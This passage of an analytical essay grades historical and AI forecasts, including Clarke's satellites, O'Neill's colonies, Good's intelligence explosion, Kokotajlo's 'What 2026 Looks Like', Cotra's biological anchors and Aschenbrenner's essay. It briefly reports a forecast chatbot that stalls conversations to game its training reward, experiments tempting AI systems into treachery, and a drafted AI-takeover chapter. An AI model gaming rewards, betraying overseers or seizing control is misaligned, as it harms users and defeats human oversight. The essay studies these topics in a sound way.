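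| Step in Clarke's article | What happened |
|---|---|
| A satellite at 42,000 km stays above one spot | Held |
| Three of them can serve the whole world | Held, except near the poles |
| Suitable radio waves pass through the upper atmosphere | Held |
| Sunlight provides enough power | Held, with solar cells in place of his steam engine |
| Rockets can reach orbit | Held |
| Crews live on the stations | Failed |
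| Atomic rockets arrive within about twenty years | Failed |

Clarke checked the important steps with numbers. He allowed for a total speed of 10 km per second to reach orbit. With an exhaust speed of 3.3 km per second, the rocket would have to weigh about 20 times as much at launch as after burning its fuel, or 37 times after accounting for gravity during the climb. He concluded that a single-stage rocket couldn't do this but one with several stages could. He had no direct evidence that radio waves could travel between the ground and space, so he suggested testing this with captured German V2 rockets or by looking for echoes from the Moon.

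Clarke wrongly expected engineers to live on board communications satellites because he had worked on radar sets full of vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often failed. In Redfern's *Arthur C. Clarke Still Looking Forward* (2005), Clarke credits the transistor with removing the need for crews.

Engineers also removed the need for crews by making vacuum tubes that lasted. In *Communications Satellites*, Whalen notes that all three early American designs still used a vacuum device, the travelling-wave tube, as their basic communications component. *The Traveling-Wave Tube in the History of Telecommunication* (2018) attributes the tube's success in space partly to its robustness and long life.

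Clarke's forecast put crews on the relay stations, which turned out to be unnecessary. An unmanned relay is much lighter than a station with living quarters and needs no regular supply flights, so this mistake made satellites look harder to build than they were. In an earlier letter, *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), Clarke had placed the three relay stations "perhaps half a century ahead". The first working satellite in a 24-hour orbit, Syncom, came in 1963, and the first commercial one, Early Bird, followed in April 1965.

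By October 1945 Clarke had become more optimistic because of atomic power. He wrote that it had brought space travel "half a century nearer" and that atomic rockets would probably take less than twenty years. The satellites did arrive in about twenty years, but on chemical rockets adapted from missiles, so the timing of his forecast was about right even though his reasoning was wrong.

Clarke also misjudged the competition from cables. He thought long-distance relay chains on the ground were hardly worth building, but Whalen reports that the first transatlantic telephone cable opened in 1956 and that fibre-optic cables ended the satellites' price advantage in the late 1980s. COMSAT, the American satellite company, first planned for dozens of satellites in lower orbits and later chose the 24-hour orbit partly because of cost, so orbital mechanics alone did not settle which satellites companies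 would buy. Clarke had wanted television broadcast directly to homes, and Whalen says the obstacles to it were political, social and artistic, including what people would pay for.

Unlike the memorandum, Clarke's article had little lasting effect, in Whalen's view, so it probably didn't cause its own forecast to come true. Its accuracy was also unusual for Clarke, who got fewer than half of his long-range predictions right by Arb's grading.

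### Space colonies

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, argued in *The Colonization of Space* (1974) that people could build comfortable, self-sufficient homes in space "within the next two decades". In *Space Colonies* (1976), he wrote that a colony of 10,000 people could be in orbit by 1990.

His programme had four main steps:

1. Rockets carry people and equipment into space cheaply and often.
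2. Workers mine the Moon and send the material to a construction site in space.
3. They use it to build solar power satellites, which collect sunlight in orbit and send the energy to Earth.
4. Electricity sales pay for the colonies, whose residents build more satellites.

Physics supports the use of lunar material. Escape speed is about 11.2 km per second from the Earth and about 2.4 km per second from the Moon. Because energy depends on the square of speed, a kilogram needs about 22 times as much energy to escape from the Earth as from the Moon. Sunlight is also stronger and steadier in orbit than on the ground.

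But the first mining equipment and the people to run it would still have to come from Earth. In the 1970s NASA expected its reusable Space Shuttle to make launches cheap by flying about once a week. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, fewer than five times a year on average, and each flight cost far more than NASA had planned.

The launch price affects every later step. Suppose a project must lift 50,000 tonnes from the Earth, and investors expect the electricity to earn $100 billion after all costs except launches. At $500 per kilogram, launches cost $25 billion and the project makes money. At $5,000 per kilogram, they cost $250 billion, so nobody funds the mine. There is then no cheap material for the power satellites, which were supposed to earn the money for the colonies.

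Nobody built the mine, the power satellites or the colonies, so we don't know whether those steps would have worked with cheap launches. Reusable rockets have since lowered launch prices considerably, but there is still no lunar mine, which suggests launch cost wasn't the only weak step. Power from space also has to compete with power stations on the ground, and even a cheap mine needs someone to fund it years before it earns anything.

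O'Neill wrote that people could build the habitats "if we so choose", and nobody chose to, so it's debatable whether he was making a forecast. But he based the claim on a cost analysis and attached dates to it. If launches cost far more than the analysis assumed, people could not have built the habitats on the terms he described.

Informed readers took O'Neill seriously at the time. A Physics Today (1978) review of books on space colonies called their scenarios easy to argue with, but added that they "may not reasonably be dismissed as fantasies". In July 1974, O'Neill wrote in the *SSI Newsletters* that the late 1980s was "not, after all, completely unreasonable" for the first colony. In support, he recalled that the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had expected the first orbital flight in 2017. Tsiolkovsky was 60 years too pessimistic, but one case is weak evidence of how often space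 projects arrive early.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker during the Second World War, set out the oldest of the arguments that AI forecasters still use. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument also has four steps:

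1. Scientists learn enough about the brain, or about thought, to design such a machine.
2. Somebody builds it, probably before the end of the twentieth century.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. There is then "unquestionably" an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good got the date wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions about AI, quotes him as calling it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the century. The site marks the prediction as incorrect because no machine had matched general human intelligence by 2000. The miss was mild, since Good had claimed only a better than even chance.

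His route to the machine also looks doubtful. He proposed a theory of how groups of brain cells represent meaning, which he thought would help designers. But the language models of the 2020s came from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a settled theory of how the brain represents meaning. He did better on hardware. In extracts from the paper hosted on organism.earth, he considers it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many calculations at once, as modern AI chips do.

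None of this tests Good's intelligence explosion, which he predicted only after an ultraintelligent machine exists. His third step is close to true by definition, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must also surpass them at designing machines.

The fourth step doesn't follow as easily. Suppose the machine takes two years to design and build its first successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into four years. But the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. If each generation takes 25% longer than the last, ten generations take more than 66 years. Both cases satisfy Good's definition, but only the first is an explosion. The definition also covers only intellectual work, while new machines may require factories and slow experiments.

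Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, though he may still be right about the mechanism. AI systems that fall well short of the machine he described already help with AI research, so researchers can study a weaker form of the process before anyone builds that machine.

### Comparing the four

The table counts the steps as listed above. Another reader could divide the arguments differently.

| Argument | Steps | What measured physics settled | What depended on prices, politics or choice |
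|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 6 | The need for uranium-235, and later the critical mass | Paying for separation, and deciding to use the bomb |
| Satellites | 7 | The orbit, coverage, solar power and rocket speed | Choice of system, and what customers would pay for |
| Space colonies | 4 | The energy needed to leave the Moon, and the sunlight in orbit | Launch prices, electricity prices and funding |
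| Intelligence explosion | 4 | Almost nothing | Research funding, and how much design work people hand to machines |

The two arguments with the most steps did best. This is consistent with the chain rule, because seven nearly certain steps can be more probable together than four doubtful ones. Most of Clarke's steps followed from well-tested laws, so adding them lowered the probability of his forecast only slightly. O'Neill's physics was also sound, but it showed only that colonies were possible, and his programme depended on their being affordable.

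The arguments also differed in how large an error would undermine them. Frisch and Peierls could be wrong by a factor of 77 because a government at war could still produce the true critical mass, and would spend almost anything to get the bomb before Germany. O'Neill had no buyer willing to spend that much. Electricity from his satellites had to be cheaper than electricity from existing power stations, so a much smaller error in launch costs could ruin the plan.

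The cases also differ in how soon anyone could check the doubtful step. Physicists corrected the critical mass within about a year, before the large separation plants existed, and a rocket or a strong transmitter was enough to answer Clarke's question about radio waves. NASA learned what frequent Shuttle flights would cost only by building the Shuttle and flying it for years. Good's fourth step was even harder to check in 1965, because nobody had a machine that could contribute much to designing its successor.

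AI scenarios like *AI 2027* contain steps of both kinds. Forecasters can measure trends in computing power and time horizons, although these trends, unlike physical laws, can change. The later dates depend heavily on R&D uplift, much as O'Neill's scenario depended on launch costs. Forecasters can at least measure the uplift from present systems and revise those dates before the later stages are due.

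## A graded case: the 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021, nearly sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it for a workshop on detailed stories about the future of AI. Almost all of its dates have now passed, so it is an unusually good test of step-by-step forecasting.

### The story

In the chapter for 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. The large companies have models of about GPT-3's size that handle images as well as text, and they train these further to answer questions or hold a conversation. The chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals think they are shallow. Programmers dream of an assistant that, when told "Buy me a USB stick", can compare prices and buy one.

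In the essay's forecast, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by 2023. Training one takes a year and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the company can earn back within another year or so. The hype is "insane" and investors fund many start-ups, though most of their products don't work yet. Self-driving cars still seem far off.

In the essay's 2024 chapter, companies refine the models they have instead of training much larger ones, and the hype starts to fade. New factories ease the chip shortage, while the United States and China use export controls and tariffs to fight over chips. AI systems misbehave only in obvious ways. For example, one stalls to keep users talking because its training rewarded long conversations. Governments and political campaigns use AI to write propaganda and test which versions change people's opinions.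 The chapter also mentions "Harris' election", but Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

In the essay's 2025, an AI system plays Diplomacy as well as human experts, and developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps in which an AI system could gain by betraying people, but the results are too inconsistent to persuade anyone.

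In the essay's version of 2026, AI assistants finally do useful work and the stock market booms, but world economic growth hasn't sped up and chips are in short supply again. The internet has split into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, which have learned to describe their own feelings and complain that the system is unjust.

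The published story stops there, but Kokotajlo had begun a chapter for 2027. In a comment he added after ChatGPT came out, he said that AI takes over the world in that draft. He had found the takeover confusing to write and wanted to post the rest. He also complained that readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had found the essay "about right" without noticing where it was heading. If someone could accept the whole story up to 2026 and still expect decades of ordinary progress, the essay's success is weak evidence for a takeover in 2027.

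### How he derived it

Kokotajlo called the trends the skeleton of the story and the events the flesh. He took most of the trends from Ajeya Cotra's forecast and adjusted them. In the near term, he expected computing costs to fall and algorithms to improve about 50% faster than she did, but he thought companies would be slightly less willing to spend. In his account, training a giant model in 2025 takes a tenth of the computation it took in 2020, and each unit of computation costs a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million.

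He chose the events by asking at each stage what the obvious next step was. He admitted that the answer often looked implausible to him and that he kept it because he couldn't think of a better one.

He didn't always stay consistent with his earlier chapters. The largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, and nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet by 2025 they are "trillions of parameters big already". He doesn't explain the jump. A writer who bases each year on the one before has to remember every detail, which gets harder as the story grows.

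### The 2025 grading

In February 2025 a reader went through the chapters for 2022 to 2024, turned each meaningful claim into a prediction and graded it. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives these results:

| Chapter | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
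| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row differs from the published one, which lists 8 partly correct and 6 wrong predictions and doesn't match the rows above it. The post also reports an average score of 1.43, but the rows give 1.34, with 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for a partly correct one. Counts of 21 correct, 8 partly correct and 6 wrong would produce 1.43. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, so the numbers may come from different drafts. The share of fully correct predictions is 54% using the rows and 60% using the counts that produce 1.43.

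Either figure is high for claims this specific. The grader was surprised that more than half held up, since Kokotajlo had offered the story as only one way things might go. But the grader spent about an hour on all the predictions, less than two minutes on each, and relied mostly on intuition with an occasional quick search.

A different grader would probably have given some different grades. This grader counted the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the three most impressive. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that it hadn't quite come true, because companies did train some bigger models that year. The grader also considered the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst, while a commenter on the post found it "completely on the money".

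Even a numerical prediction was hard to grade. Kokotajlo had written that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the grade depended on finding the largest actual run. The grader first used a model that had taken about a fourteenth as many calculations, then accepted a reader's suggestion to use xAI's Grok-2, which took 3 × 10²⁵.

The grader tried unsuccessfully to get a second opinion from an AI model, o3-mini. The model's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. o3-mini had no web search, and it graded a prediction for 2030, which was still five years away.

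### Did the errors build up?

The share of correct predictions fell each year, as we would expect if mistakes in one chapter led to mistakes in the next, but there are too few predictions to rule out chance. If Kokotajlo had been equally accurate about 2022 and 2024, a fall at least as steep as the one observed, from 7 of 9 correct to 7 of 16, would occur by chance about 11% of the time. That calculation treats the predictions as independent, but many of them share a cause, which makes large swings between years even more likely.

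The chapters also cover different subjects. The 2022 chapter is nearly all about models and products, while the 2024 chapter has long passages on propaganda, censorship and chip factories. It seemed to the grader that technical claims did better than claims about society, as they did for Arb's three science-fiction writers. Forecasts about the more distant future also tend to be less accurate, even when they aren't derived from forecasts for earlier years.

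Following particular mistakes through the story gives better evidence. Kokotajlo expected a wave of AI propaganda in 2024 and based his forecast of a divided internet in 2026 on it. Neither appeared. In his story, the game-trained agents of 2025 led to the game-playing assistants of 2026. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, so he called the shortage he forecast for 2026 "new". According to Collier, the shortage had actually got worse in the meantime.

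So errors did carry forward, but they didn't make every later prediction wrong. Useful assistants arrived about when he expected, even though the step that was supposed to lead to them had failed, because developers wanted them enough to find another way to build them. There was no comparable pressure for the internet to divide.

### The chapters for 2025 and 2026

No similar count seems to exist for the last two chapters. The fullest assessment is Kokotajlo's candid but informal grading of his own predictions in his 2026 interview with Collier.

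They agreed that the essay got several predictions right. Developers did turn to making models work for longer and coordinating several of them, and AI assistants became useful for serious work. Safety researchers published many experiments that tempted AI systems into treachery, and people argued about what the results meant. Kokotajlo had foreseen part of that argument. In the essay, researchers can also get an AI system to explain that Islam is true. He meant this as a control, because a model's alarming statements prove less if people can coax it into saying almost anything. He later tried to get ChatGPT to do the same and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing.

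He counted the video games and the separate internets as misses. The essay had also predicted that a popular LessWrong post of 2025 would turn out to be mostly the work of an AI system, but he couldn't recall one.

Kokotajlo is less sure about propaganda. He told Collier he had "basically missed this", but also that the effect might be as big as he had predicted without anyone noticing. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and a company that wanted to influence its users would try to hide it. That is a fair point, but it makes the prediction very hard to refute. His prediction of a divided internet is easier to judge because everyone would have seen the split. In 2025 he joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the launch of Trump's Truth Social put that prediction "basically on track". A year later he accepted that it had failed, partly because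 many left-wing users had stayed on Twitter.

### Timing

The essay's timing errors go in both directions.

| Development | Year in the essay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that repays training costs | 2023 | 2023 |
| American controls on chip exports to China | 2024 | 2022 |
| End of the chip shortage | 2024 | Hadn't happened by early 2026 |
| Models that reason at length before answering | 2025 | Late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 |
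| Expert play at Diplomacy | 2025 | 2022, with a qualification |
| Useful AI assistants | 2026 | 2025 to 2026 |
| Hundreds of millions of chatbot users | 2026 | Earlier; Kokotajlo put it in the billions by 2026 |

The essay's forecast about revenue was impressively close. By the end of 2023, OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year, and training a leading model cost somewhat over $100 million. Few people expected that in 2021, when chatbots of this kind had hardly any paying users.

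Two of the other rows depend on how you read them. Kokotajlo wrote of 2024 that the United States and China "are in a full-on chip battle now", which was true that year. It counts as an error only because he introduced it as a new development. The Diplomacy prediction needs a qualification because Meta's program Cicero, as Kokotajlo remembers it, matched good players only while they didn't know they were playing a machine. He had also expected such a success to come with a general method for training agents, which Cicero's designers hadn't found.

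Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth, replying that the essay contains no robots and that he had, if anything, underestimated how quickly people would take up AI. But chatbot adoption is weak evidence about how long construction takes. The chip factories are the only large physical project in the story, and Kokotajlo was too optimistic about them, which fits Collier's pattern but is too little evidence to settle the general question.

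### Causes

Kokotajlo was broadly right that agents would come from combining language models with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and is rewarded for good results. Researchers had used this method in the 2010s to build game-playing programs, and he wrongly assumed that the training would still consist of games rather than mathematics, coding and web research.

He said he got video games wrong because he hadn't checked the economics. Most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process a constant stream of images. That is very expensive, and a company would gain little revenue from offering a model that does it. "I should have done more napkin math," he told Collier. He had come up with the idea by asking what people could do with the technology, but hadn't properly asked whether anyone would pay for it.

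The prediction about politics failed for a different reason. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to Kokotajlo to favor the left in their moderation decisions. He extended that trend, added AI, and inferred that the right would build its own internet in response. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, and some companies moved towards Trump. Partisan sites like Truth Social and Bluesky did appear, but Collier and Kokotajlo agreed that AI hadn't caused them.

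Kokotajlo was partly right about what chatbots would say about their feelings. As he predicted, companies first trained their models to deny having feelings, and some later moved away from that. He had expected competition for users to drive the change, because flat denials make for dull conversation. Collier thought the companies' convictions had mattered more, at least at Anthropic and xAI, and Kokotajlo conceded he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

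### How unusual was it in 2021?

The best-known praise for the essay comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote, then added, "Okay, not literally all", and listed the chip controls, Diplomacy and the missing propaganda as exceptions. He was introducing *AI 2027*, which he helped write, so he had an interest in the essay's reputation.

Alexander emphasised how little evidence was available at the time, and claimed that only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI. A note in the essay contradicts that claim. The day after posting the essay, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users and brought in $420 million a year. Those chatbots were probably much weaker than ChatGPT, but they were some evidence that people would pay to talk to a machine.

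Informed people may have found much of the story unsurprising. Thane Ruthenis (2025), writing on LessWrong, called it "surprisingly prescient" but wondered whether someone who followed the field closely in 2021 would have thought it a slightly boring default prediction. Kokotajlo replied that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time that it seemed about right. He was recalling this years later, and people who disliked the essay may not have written to him. But his account makes the forecast sound less original, which makes it somewhat more credible coming from him.

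The grader's scores support the same conclusion. The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty on Arb's five-point scale and multiplied it by the prediction's correctness, for an average of 3.37. Dividing this by the average correctness of 1.43 gives the typical difficulty of the predictions that earned points, about 2.4. On Arb's scale, 2 means that experts already agreed and 3 means speculative but in line with existing trends. The same calculation for Asimov gives about 3. So Kokotajlo earned points mostly on predictions that well-informed people would have agreed with. The predictions marked as wrong were all among his more daring ones, with a difficulty of at least 3.

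He might not object to this. He told Thane that the best way to predict unusually well is to watch the right things while nobody else is watching, and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. If that is right, a good part of his success came from his choice of subject. That advantage should shrink as more people follow AI closely, because they will already expect most of what a basic extrapolation would show.

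### Remembered because it succeeded

People still discuss the essay largely because it did well. Few would have graded it if it had failed, so its record is a poor guide to how well the method usually does.

An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose twenty people had written such essays in 2021, each with a 40% chance of getting any one of 35 independent predictions right. They would average 14 correct predictions, but the best of the twenty would typically get about 19, which is Kokotajlo's score in the table. If the predictions shared causes, the best score would typically be even higher.

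There probably weren't twenty such essays, since Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that hardly anyone was writing stories of this kind. The essay also attracted some attention before its predictions could be checked. Two newsletters linked to it within a month, and OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year later, which Alexander presents as a result of the essay. Selection therefore explains less of its success than it would for a forecast that someone found only afterwards.

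The same problem affects other forecasts of that time. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, predicted that Elon Musk would return to building advanced AI in 2023. Musk launched xAI in July 2023. TIME's profile *Dan Hendrycks* opens with this success but doesn't cover how his other predictions turned out.

To correct for selection, a grader would have to choose forecasts without knowing how they did, for example by taking every dated AI forecast that appeared on one site in 2021 and 2022. The other stories from Kokotajlo's workshop would be a good place to start. Several people should grade each forecast, and someone who sees only what was known in 2021 should rate its difficulty.

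Nobody seems to have done this, but a few similar forecasts do have grades. The closest in form is a timeline for 2022 to 2025 that a much less famous writer posted in 2022 and graded in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). Of its 19 predictions about AI, 6 got an A or A+, 3 were in the B range, 3 were in the C range, and 7 got a D or an F. The writer had expected an AI system to fool ordinary people in a ten-minute conversation in 2022, and to learn to play most video games in 2023. Commenters thought even some of the high grades were generous. One A+ was for AI writing a whole book from a page of instructions, but the book had needed extensive guidance from a human author.

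That is a noticeably worse record than Kokotajlo's, though letter grades don't correspond exactly to his grader's categories. The timeline's accuracy didn't decline for later years. Across all subjects, none of its 2 predictions for 2022 got an A or A+, compared with 3 of 11 for 2023, 5 of 10 for 2024 and 3 of 8 for 2025. The 2025 figures include a prediction that the sun would rise. The timeline's author mostly expected things too soon, and listed separate events without deriving each from the one before.

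*2023 in AI predictions* explains that Jessica Taylor records predictions when she sees them and sets an email reminder for the date each falls due, so that she doesn't remember only the successes. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) assessed 12 predictions about 2025. Only one was clearly correct, and it came from the sceptic Gary Marcus. Another was partly correct. Nine of the ten failures overestimated AI. Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it, so her collection isn't a fair sample, but it does show that bold predictions about AI were not always right.

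Graders have also assessed *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. A mid-2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fall behind, as wrong. An earlier evaluation, *How did Leo do*, identified revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had forecast a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure that spring was $60 billion. Because this essay was also famous, grading it doesn't solve the selection problem.

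Grading an obscure forecast would be more useful, and *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* is a good candidate. A robotics engineer wrote it to decide what to work on, after a few days' thought, and didn't expect it to be very accurate. Nobody appears to have graded it. *AI 2027* avoids part of the problem in another way, because it became famous before most of its predictions came due.

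## Forecasts that multiply estimated quantities

Some AI forecasters estimate quantities, such as the growth in spending on computers, and combine them to calculate a date. Readers can later replace each estimate with the actual value and recalculate to see which mistakes mattered. Kokotajlo's essay is much harder to grade this way because it makes its predictions in sentences, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence came true.

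### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, whose trends Kokotajlo used in his essay. In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, she estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's explainer, *Biological Anchors*, describes her method. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would take to train an artificial neural network that does the same amount. She forecast that transformative AI would arrive in the year when somebody could afford that training.

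Forecasters measure this computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ of them. A larger target comes within reach as companies spend more, hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. Multiplying the growth rates of these three trends gives the growth in effective compute, the computation available for training adjusted for how efficiently researchers can use it.

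Cotra didn't know which comparison with biology was right, so she used several "anchors" and gave each a weight. Some assumed that a network comparable to the brain would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, with longer tasks needing more computation. The most demanding anchor was all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

A simplified example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the target is 10³⁵ FLOP, which is twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 needed, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold each year. The number of years, n, satisfies

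3.6ⁿ = 10¹²

so n = 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 12 / 0.556, or about 21.6 years. Starting from 2020, the target becomes affordable around 2042. Cotra's full model spread its probability over several targets and let growth slow down, and its median was about 2050.

### The estimate that was wrong

Alexander (2026) writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most people who discuss the question now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. To find out which of Cotra's estimates had made her date so late, he used a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Crox compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of Tom Davidson, who had updated her model in 2023, with later data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

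Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't allow for companies training their models for longer. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to be 30% a year but was about 200%.

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training the largest models | 2.8× | 3.6× |
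| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product of the two) | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Years needed to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 21.6 | 11.7 |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by 1.3, and the last row repeats the simplified calculation. Using the measured rates moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Correcting only the rate for algorithms gives 13 years, or 2033, so that one input accounts for most of the error.

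Cotra took her estimate mainly from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, which is equivalent to progress of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can improve directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative model to improve on. In the simplified example, 68% a year would have given 18 years instead of 21.6. Her adjustment therefore added about three and a half years to the error, and the evidence she started from added another five.

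Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have a lot to improve, than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The newer estimates are also inexact. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply that the computation needed halves every 6 to 8 months. They agree well but measure somewhat different things. Epoch's covers the computation needed for training, while another infers efficiency from falling prices.

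Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this before the data came in, and Alexander quotes his complaint that "she spent time on the wrong things". He objected mainly to a different input, Moore's law, but he was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that are little more than guesses.

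A wider range of uncertainty could have allowed for the error, but the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, pointed out that the model used single values for some of its most important inputs when it should have used ranges. Two estimates of algorithmic progress that differ by a few tens of percentage points give very different amounts of effective compute after twenty years of compounding.

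Alexander finds the episode encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. However, that date only looks good because it agrees with current forecasts, many of which use the same data on computation and algorithms. The retrospective has tested the growth rates but not the target, because transformative AI hasn't arrived.

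### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, because brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant.

Earlier forecasts of this type give him some support. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used similar reasoning around 2000, and both chose the late 2020s. The group considers this a surprisingly good record compared with what others were saying at the time. But only Moravec's first date has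 passed, and that forecast was wrong.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that most of the critique targets assumptions Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make. Cotra doesn't claim to know how transformative AI will be developed, and her estimates of computation are only one input to an overall view of when it will arrive.

Alexander argues more mathematically that the choice of anchor makes little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a brain that has to master tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. In the simplified example, a rough target can be good enough because a tenfold error in it moves the date by about a year at the measured growth rate. If the true requirement is between 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, the earliest and latest dates are less than 14 years apart at that rate, or 25 years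 apart at the rate Cotra expected.

This weakens Yudkowsky's objection but doesn't remove it. The comparison with the brain is useful if it gets within a few orders of magnitude of the computation actually required. If it is further off, or if computation alone isn't enough, correct growth rates won't make the forecast accurate.

Yudkowsky also said that if he had to guess which way Cotra was wrong, her dates were too late. He expected AI to arrive sooner, either because existing methods would produce results quickly or because researchers would invent better ones. So far the first has happened, and Alexander sees no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right about the direction of the error.

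### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* adds orders of magnitude, which is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as Cotra's model does. He expected computation and algorithms each to increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2. Together they would increase it about tenfold each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He then added a contribution from using models better, for example by giving them tools and letting them reason for longer.

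Epoch's figures in Alexander's retrospective closely match these rates. Growth of 3.6 times a year in computation is 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, and growth of 3.0 times a year in algorithms is 0.48. Aschenbrenner was writing four years after Cotra, with better data, so the match is less impressive than it would have been in 2020, but his forecast doesn't contain her main error.

The step from effective compute to what the models can do is more doubtful, because it relies on judgement, while the quantities leading up to it can be measured. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student. He inferred that another jump of the same size would produce systems able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027. No formula converts orders of magnitude into school years, and a system can pass a high-school exam without having a student's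 other abilities.

After that, the essay becomes an ordinary step-by-step forecast. In it, very many copies of the automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which is a version of Good's intelligence explosion. The American government then realises what is at stake and takes charge of developing the most advanced AI, in what Aschenbrenner calls "The Project". These later steps include few numbers that a reader could check in advance.

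The 2026 scorecard follows the same pattern:

| Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|
| Growth in what AI systems can do | On track |
| Pace of scaling | On track |
| Capital spending | On track |
| Human-level AI by 2027 | Open |
| State-run American project | Open |
| Freely available models fall behind | Wrong |

All three successful forecasts predicted that trends would continue. The two still open are the conclusions that Aschenbrenner most wanted readers to accept, so we can't yet tell much from the scorecard about whether he was right to draw them.

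He expected freely available models to fall behind because the leading companies would keep their best algorithms secret. The scorecard marks this as wrong because China's DeepSeek and Qwen models were only about three to six months behind the best. That grade is open to dispute because some of the Chinese progress may come from distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. If so, the leading companies could have kept their algorithms secret, as he expected, without freely available models falling behind. The scorecard's creator wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be a fairer verdict.

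Aschenbrenner's claims about a race between America and China are also hard to grade. Chinese companies look more competitive than they did in 2024, which counts somewhat in his favor. But critics saw little sign of a state-led Chinese push to build ever larger models. China was spending far less on AI than America, and its government was discouraging imports of Nvidia chips that Chinese AI companies wanted. He also predicted Chinese state espionage. The lack of public evidence for it is only weak evidence against his prediction, because successful espionage is usually kept secret.

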